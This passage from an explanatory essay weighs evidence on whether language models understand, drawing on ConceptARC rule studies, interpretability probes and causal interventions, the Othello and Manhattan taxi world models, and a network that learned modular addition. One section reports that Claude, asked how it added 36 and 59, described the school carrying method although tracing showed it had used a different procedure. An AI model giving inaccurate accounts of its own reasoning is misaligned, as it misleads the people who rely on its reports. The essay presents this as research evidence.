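The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no one who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. But many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one in regular metre. Using a concept can require skill as well as understanding, and without human scores on the same tasks we can't tell how much of the failure rate comes from a lack of skill.

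A further problem is that their automated version, which used exam questions, can count a right answer as a failure. Each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded its answers, and the researchers counted a failure whenever the grade differed from the expected one. In one case Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then wrongly rejected its answer. The models also had to produce slightly wrong answers on request, so a model that accidentally gave a right answer and graded it as right would count as failing.

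All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. We would have to run the same tests on those models to know whether they have the same fault.

People can usually understand a novel long before they can write one. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues proposed that this order need not hold for machines, which may be better at generating text and images than at understanding them. Their experiments supported the idea overall, though results varied by task.

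The table above shows how much such comparisons depend on scoring. By the share of wrong answers, the models were better at recognising examples than at producing them, but the correction for guessing reversed that result. The correction is reasonable because a random guess can correctly classify a poem as a sonnet but can't write one. As a measurement of particular models, West and colleagues' work is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that good generation does not guarantee good comprehension, so each needs its own test.

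### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct answer is better evidence of understanding if the tester knows which rule produced it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three reasoning models to solve 480 ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule they had used. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, worked on the examples for some other reason, or did not work.

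One puzzle shows a row of colours and asks for the one in the middle. A typical human rule was to select the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it sorted the colours by the digits that represented them in the model's input, and those digits were assigned arbitrarily.

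| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that would probably fail if the sizes, positions or colour codes changed.

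The rule a model states may not be the one it used. The researchers compared the stated rules with the models' answers and found that the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, including wrong answers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the stated rule is a guide to the model's method. The rules also varied from run to run. When each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule was classified the same way all three times in only a little over half the cases.

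The comparison with people is less certain. About 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify, so the true human figure could be well above 7%. People also saw pictures, while the models in the table received numbers. People given only rows of digits might also look for numerical patterns. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but say they are challenging the claim that high scores on the numerical version show humanlike abstraction. Their results count against that claim regardless of how people would respond to digits.

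Many rules fit any small set of examples, and the "right" one is the one people find natural, so an unintended rule may still be reasonable. A rule about colour codes, however, depends on how someone happened to write the puzzle down. Using one in a grid puzzle is equivalent to relying on surface structure.

When the same models received the puzzles as images, the problem reversed, and their scores understated what they had worked out. With programming tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often had trouble reading the grid's size from the image, so they could recognise a rule and still fail to apply it.

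The team did not test later models, so it is unknown whether the leading systems of 2026 still rely on unintended rules. Higher scores on ARC puzzles would not resolve this, because o3's score was already above the human score.

### When the test hides an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam on a subject she knows well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that a single success or failure does not establish whether a model has an ability.

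Scores can depend heavily on how a test is presented. In the study by Beger and colleagues, o3 without programming tools got 77% of the grids right when the puzzles were given as numbers, but only 6% when the same puzzles were given as images. Programming tools raised the image score to 29%, probably because the model could run image-analysis software.

The score with numbers shows that o3 was better able to solve these puzzles than the 6% alone would suggest. The gain from tools may mean that the images blocked an ability the model already had, as tiny print might in an examination, and that the software removed part of the obstacle. Alternatively, seeing how a grid is laid out may be part of the ability, and the software may have supplied some of it. On that interpretation, the 6% and the 29% belong to different systems, the model alone and the model with its tools. The scores alone do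 not show which interpretation is right.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always means it lacks the ability being tested. In their grammar example, a tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Answering the question requires the model to talk about grammar as well as to have learned it, so a model may answer wrongly and still give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar case in tests about false beliefs, where a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the correct ending a higher probability.

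Another bias is to compare machines with an idealised human, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation* (discussed in *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). A critic might demand near-perfect scores from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips. People got only 73% of the ConceptARC grids right, so the same score from a model would be a poor reason to deny that it can reason about shapes.

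The distinction between competence and performance can also make a claim of understanding impossible to refute, if every success counts as competence and every failure as interference. Anyone who blames a failure on interference should therefore say what interfered and predict how the system will perform without it. If a model fails because it loses track of a long puzzle, it should improve when it can keep notes, and it should already do well on short puzzles of the same kind. The notes must not contain the answer, and a shallow method should not gain as much from them.

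### Results that would favour understanding

Testers can combine these precautions in a small set of related items. The following table takes the sentence about the soldiers and women, adds two more with their roles reversed, and shows what "several" would refer to under three shallow rules.

| Sentence | Natural reading | Nearest noun | Always the soldiers | "Fall" goes with women, "miss" with soldiers |
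|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall | women | right | wrong | right |
| The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several miss | soldiers | wrong | right | right |
| The women fired at the soldiers and I saw several fall | soldiers | right | right | wrong |
| The women fired at the soldiers and I saw several miss | women | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each rule answers two of the four items correctly. A system that answers all four correctly must combine the last word with information about who fired at whom. If testers count a family as solved only when all four answers are right, a system that guesses will solve one family in 16, compared with one item in two when items are scored separately.

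A more elaborate rule could still succeed by linking "fall" to whoever comes after "at" and "miss" to whoever comes before "fired". Reversing the order would defeat that rule, as in "The women came under fire from the soldiers, and I saw several fall." Changing the situation would also defeat it. If the sentence were "The soldiers fired blanks at the women from a collapsing balcony, and I saw several fall," most readers would suppose that the soldiers fell. A system with a record of the event could use the same facts about guns and balconies in all these sentences, while a set of surface rules would need a new exception for each.

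The items should also be new. Testers can write them after a model's training ends, or control the training text. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models trained only on sentences in which the subject stands next to its verb. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They could not have copied this from their training text, and agreement with the nearest noun would have produced "is". The result is evidence that the models learned a rule of grammar. It does not show that they represented keys or cabinets, but the same method could test knowledge of events.

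Understanding becomes the better explanation if a system solves whole families of new items, changes its answer when a relevant fact changes, and keeps it when only the wording changes. The system should also be able to state the rule, apply it and correct a mistaken application, at least about as reliably as people who take the same test. A shallow method is the better explanation if the system succeeds only when the cues are present, or if it repeats the familiar answer after a change that should reverse it.

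The kinds of errors a system makes are also evidence. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of the items correctly. The first makes most of its mistakes in long passages, and makes fewer when it can keep notes. The second makes most of its mistakes in short sentences where the nearest noun or the most common phrase suggests the wrong answer, and keeping notes doesn't help. Only the first system's mistakes look like those of someone who understands the sentences but sometimes loses track.

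## What is found inside language models

Two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. In the stories about Ana's key, one program might keep a record of where the key is while another applies a long list of rules about wording. A tester who sees only the answers has to keep writing stories until the rules fail to tell the two apart. Someone who can look inside can check more directly, because only the first program should contain a state that changes when the key moves and stays the same when the story is reworded.

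Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to identify the computations a trained network performs. They can record every number the network computes, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a token, each layer adds something to that token's vector. A common hypothesis is that the model represents a property, such as furriness, as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. Researchers call such a direction a *feature*, and one way to look for it is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier. Following the description by Beckmann and Queloz, a probe for Ana's key would take four steps:

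1. Choose a property and a layer, such as whether the key is in the drawer and the model's tenth layer.
2. Run the model on many stories with known answers, and record the vector x that the layer produces for each.
3. Adjust a list of weights w and a number b until w · x + b is positive for stories in which the key is in the drawer and negative for the others.
4. Check the probe on new stories.

In a made-up model whose vectors contain only two numbers, training might give the probe w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A vector of (3, 1) then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe classifies the key as in the drawer. A vector of (1, 3) scores −2, so the probe classifies the key as elsewhere.

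If the key is in the drawer only in stories that end with the word "drawer", the probe may learn to detect the word instead of the key's location. A complicated probe can also compute the location itself, even if the model doesn't represent it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a well-informed classifier could find jet streams in their numbers. A linear probe like the one above provides better evidence than a complex one because it can only separate cases that the model has already arranged on either side of a flat boundary.

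Even a good linear probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may never use it. A *causal intervention* tests whether it does. Researchers shift the vector away from the "drawer" direction and towards the "garage" direction, then ask where the key is. If the model relies on that state, it should now answer "the garage". Researchers also make changes of the same size in random directions, to check whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect.

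In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought up the bridge in every conversation and, when asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge. The feature clearly influences the output, but the model was not using it normally in this experiment. An intervention would be more convincing if researchers could predict the particular wrong answer it would produce.

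### Back to the interlingua

The bridge feature responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes that responds to the word in different languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. Nobody designed these features, but they look a little like the common base that Weaver hoped all languages would share.

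Google researchers reported early signs of internal states shared across languages in 2017. They trained a single network to translate between English and several other languages, and it could then translate between pairs it had seen no examples of, such as Portuguese and Spanish. When they plotted its internal states, sentences with the same meaning tended to lie close together whatever their language. The plot suggested that the languages shared internal states, but it could not show that the network used those states to translate.

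In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers traced how the model completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, it used shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with separate features for the language of the reply. When the researchers replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt.

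The shared states may not be neutral between languages. The Anthropic team found that these states had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages. In 2024 another group examined Llama 2, a Meta model trained mostly on English, using the *logit lens*. This method treats a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and reads off the word it would produce. When the model translated from French into Chinese, the English word often appeared in the middle layers before the Chinese one. The model may have used English as an intermediate step, or its shared states may have been closer to English words than to words in other languages.

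These findings do not amount to the interlingua that early designers wanted, which had to record who did what to whom. Most of the evidence concerns single concepts and simple relations such as "opposite". For example, a shared feature for "proposal" would not specify whether the rejected proposal was Ravi's or Mohan's.

However, a language model may avoid one problem that the early designers had. In CETA, the Grenoble system, the interlingua replaced the original wording, so the system lost the information about whether a sentence had been passive. A language model's layers mostly add to a vector without erasing what is there, so details of wording can remain available alongside the shared concepts.

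### A model that tracks a game board

The board game Othello offers a simple way to test whether a model keeps track of a changing situation, like those described in stories and conversations. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds a square.

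Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Beckmann and Queloz report that it nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening withheld from training. The model could not have memorised those games, which made up a quarter of all possible ones, because they were not in its training data.

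Linear probes at first failed to find the board inside the model. More complex probes succeeded, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a sceptic could say that the probes, rather than the model, had computed the board. Neel Nanda and others then labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and linear probes could read every square almost perfectly. The model had represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

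Both teams also edited the board inside the model. After Li's team changed a disc's colour, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. A method that used only the sequence of moves would not be expected to do this, because the sequence had not changed. For this small world, the result is strong evidence that the model uses a conceptual representation.

The model does not always rely on its internal representation of the board. Nanda's team found that it seemed to use this representation less consistently near the end of a game, and suggested that simpler rules might take less computation when few moves remain. Other researchers found narrow rules that apply only when someone plays a particular square, and units that track how far a game has progressed and make moves common at that stage more likely.

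### Taxi routes and lost positions

Evidence from a larger world at first seemed to suggest the opposite. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was written as a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The models never saw the map, which had 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

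Legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding. The team showed this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The team therefore tested whether models treated two routes to the same intersection alike, since both allow the same onward journeys. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, where a perfect map would score 1. When the researchers forced it to detour on one move out of ten, by taking the legal turn it rated least likely, only 6% of its rides were valid. A third model, trained on random routes, did much better, but the map the team reconstructed from its rides contained streets with impossible orientations.

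Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and found that the one trained on random routes did contain an accurate map. To test whether the model used the map, they put the taxi one move from its destination and changed its recorded position to another intersection that was also one move away, in a different direction. In 200 such cases, the model made the move that fitted the edited position 93% of the time. It never made that move without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

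The first column of figures in the table comes from Vafa and colleagues, and the other two come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Treats two routes to the same place alike (maximum 1) | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where the edit usually worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 17.1% | 16.9% |
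| Random | 0.50 | 99.6% | 94.0% |

The model that found the shortest routes had one of the poorest maps, so its impressive output was a poor guide to what it contained. This model also shows the limits of probes. Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time, but editing the position worked most of the time at only 15% of intersections. Either the model did not use most of the information the probe read, or it stored that information in a form the edit could not change.

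If the random-route model had a good map, its illegal turns must have another cause. Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of them to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model packs its states for thousands of intersections into a small space, where they overlap. When the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, the state for its true position becomes weak, and the state for another intersection can then be stronger. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in one of the harder tests. When the researchers strengthened the state for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Either the repair was incomplete or the model also had other problems.

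A person can have an accurate map and still give bad directions by mistaking one corner for another. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the map only if it produces all the valid routes and no others, and this model failed that test. Dr Decode would side with Beckmann and colleagues, who look for the map inside the model. Beckmann and Queloz had already argued that language models can understand, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

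Some of the weakness may also come from unfinished training. The original models made only one pass through the rides. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), whose models made six passes, reports that performance on this task generally does not level off after one.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests of taxi models to two Othello models. The one trained on computer-generated games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. Beckmann and Queloz cite the championship model as a sign of broad understanding, because squares far from a move influenced its choice. Given the test results, that influence could equally reflect habits of expert play, which a model can pick up without a reliable record of the board.

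### Orbits without gravity

Vafa et al. (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They gave a trained model a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned the law should have needed little data, since the force is a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them. This model predicted orbits accurately, but the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and investigates why.

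A model could predict orbits well without representing forces, by continuing a curve of the right shape. Kepler described the shapes of orbits decades before Newton explained them. The result is therefore evidence against Newtonian understanding, but the model may still represent something about orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also judges the model by what it does after further training. As with the taxis, it is hard to tell from such a test whether the model lacks the law or contains it but fails to apply it.

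### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding, each of which consists in grasping connections. *Conceptual understanding* is grasping the connections between different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is the bridge feature, which responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, responds more strongly to that bridge than to anything else, and affects what the model writes.

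*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Some facts, like this one, are fixed during training, while others, like the state of the Othello board, change as the model reads. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a medical example that shows why such connections matter. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Tracing showed a path to this answer through a feature for pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that fits the symptoms, although the words in the question could have led to the answer directly. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, a sign of a different illness that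 was also a candidate.

The doctor with the puzzling patient needed this kind of evidence. It is a reason to trust similar answers about pre-eclampsia, but it shows little about how the model diagnoses other conditions.

*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. The best evidence for it comes from a small network that Nanda and others trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all the sums in its training data right but did badly on new ones, much like LOOK-UP in the example of falling objects. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

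The team found that the network did this by turning each number into an angle, as on a dial with 113 positions, and adding the angles. A full turn brings the dial back to its starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113. One dial is too imprecise, because an answer's score is the cosine of its angular distance from the right position. If the right answer is 13 and scores 1, then 12 and 14 both score 0.998. The network therefore added the scores from dials turning at five different speeds. On a dial that turns 40 times as fast, for example, 12 and 14 would score about −0.61.

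The network had in effect changed from LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. Its training penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions, so the result also supports the argument that compression can lead a system to an underlying rule. But the example fits awkwardly at the top of a hierarchy, because the network had found a principle without the knowledge of the world that the lower levels are supposed to supply. It only did addition, and there is no sign that it connected its numbers to apples or anything else that people count.

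### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A general language model has much to learn besides arithmetic, and it may not settle on a single method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes Anthropic researchers tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path used stored associations with similar sums to estimate the total at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the correct answer.

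Neither path can do the sum alone. The estimate only has to be within five of the true total, because the other path supplies the last digit. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the model would probably have got the sum wrong. So the rough estimate doesn't show that Claude was merely guessing.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which one adds the ones, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. Claude had actually used a different method. Tests that ask a model to state its rule can miss this kind of mismatch. Beger and colleagues compared the rules that models stated with the models' answers, but that check would not have caught this case, since the school method also gives 95.

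Language models sometimes use one procedure for many tasks. When someone asks Llama-3.1-8B which month is eight months after June, it turns the question into 8 + 6 and adds with the same 28 units that it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers turn 14 into February. A shared procedure is better evidence that the model will handle new cases than one that works for only one kind of question.

### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

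Queloz and Beckmann call this mixture of mechanisms working in parallel *polyphony*. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new group works from notes left on a table, some written by experts and some by people who judged a witness by his manner, and at the end the jury must return one verdict.

Because of polyphony, a model may have no single mechanism for a task. In one study, researchers searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 20 times for a small set of connections that could do a task by itself, and each time discouraged the search from reusing connections it had already found. They found several sets with little overlap. Other researchers studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When they suppressed a component that supplied "Mary", backup components in later layers took over.

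If researchers disable a state inside a model and the answer changes as predicted, they have good evidence that the model was using that state. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have been using the state, or another part of the model may have compensated for its loss.

Polyphony also makes it risky to infer one ability from another. Researchers found that a model trained to classify film reviews did well partly by relying on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the classification. A good score can therefore depend on a mechanism that will fail on other reviews. Even when the mechanism behind an answer is sound, the model may use a different one for a related task. GPT-4o's failure to write the rhyme it had just explained suggests this.

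A model's failures can also be misleading, because it may contain mechanisms that do the task correctly but are outweighed by others. Researchers found machinery in some models that correctly identifies whether an argument is valid from its form. When a valid argument has absurd premises, mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are believable can outweigh that machinery. In another study, language models made errors in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms overrode reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% in some cases.

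The bracket study offers evidence for attributing the failure to interference, because the researchers identified the model's reliable components and showed that strengthening them corrected the errors.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its machinery is, from its *hold*, which depends on how reliably that machinery controls the output. Further training may sometimes improve the hold more than the depth. In a 2026 study they cite, researchers found that a model without reasoning training already contained states for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. Adding a simple classifier to choose which move to trigger next closed most of the gap between this model and one trained to reason.

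People also use shortcuts and parallel processes, and the brain can often do one task in several ways. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but think people coordinate their partial abilities more reliably than current language models do.

### Whether it is still only statistics

Deflationists accept many of these findings but deny that they show understanding. They argue that the bridge feature and the Othello board are only useful variables that any efficient predictor would contain, and that calling them concepts adds nothing.

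Whether these models are just statistical depends on what "statistical" means. If it means counting which words or moves usually follow which, the claim is false of several of them. Counts of move sequences do not explain why editing one disc changes the Othello model's legal moves, and a table of known sums cannot provide the answer to a new one. If "statistical" covers any computation learned from data, the claim is true, but it applies equally to a network that memorised its answers and to the one with the dials. Anyone deciding which to trust still has to distinguish between them, which is the point of Queloz and Beckmann's reintroduction argument.

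A deflationist can still ask what makes an internal state *about* the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that such a state does what a representation should do, because it responds to the right things, the system uses it to succeed, and it can be wrong. The taxi model's state for an intersection is wrong when it becomes active at a different corner, because training shaped that state to track the taxi. Searle could still object that "right" and "wrong" here depend on people's purposes.

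Deflationists have a stronger case when they question how far the evidence extends. Much of it comes from small networks trained on one task, from older language models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, or from single prompts. The tracing method replaces parts of the model with an easier-to-read approximation and leaves some of the computation unexplained. Researchers also disagree about how reliably the *sparse autoencoder*, a common tool for finding features, identifies the ones a model really uses. In a 2025 study, it produced seemingly interpretable features even from untrained networks.

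Queloz and Beckmann reply that if small models can form sound mechanisms, larger ones should be able to too, and they cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise at least as well. This makes it plausible that the leading models of 2026 contain similar mechanisms, but does not show how often those mechanisms control their answers. The Othello model still seemed to switch to simpler rules near the end of a game, even though it represented the board accurately.
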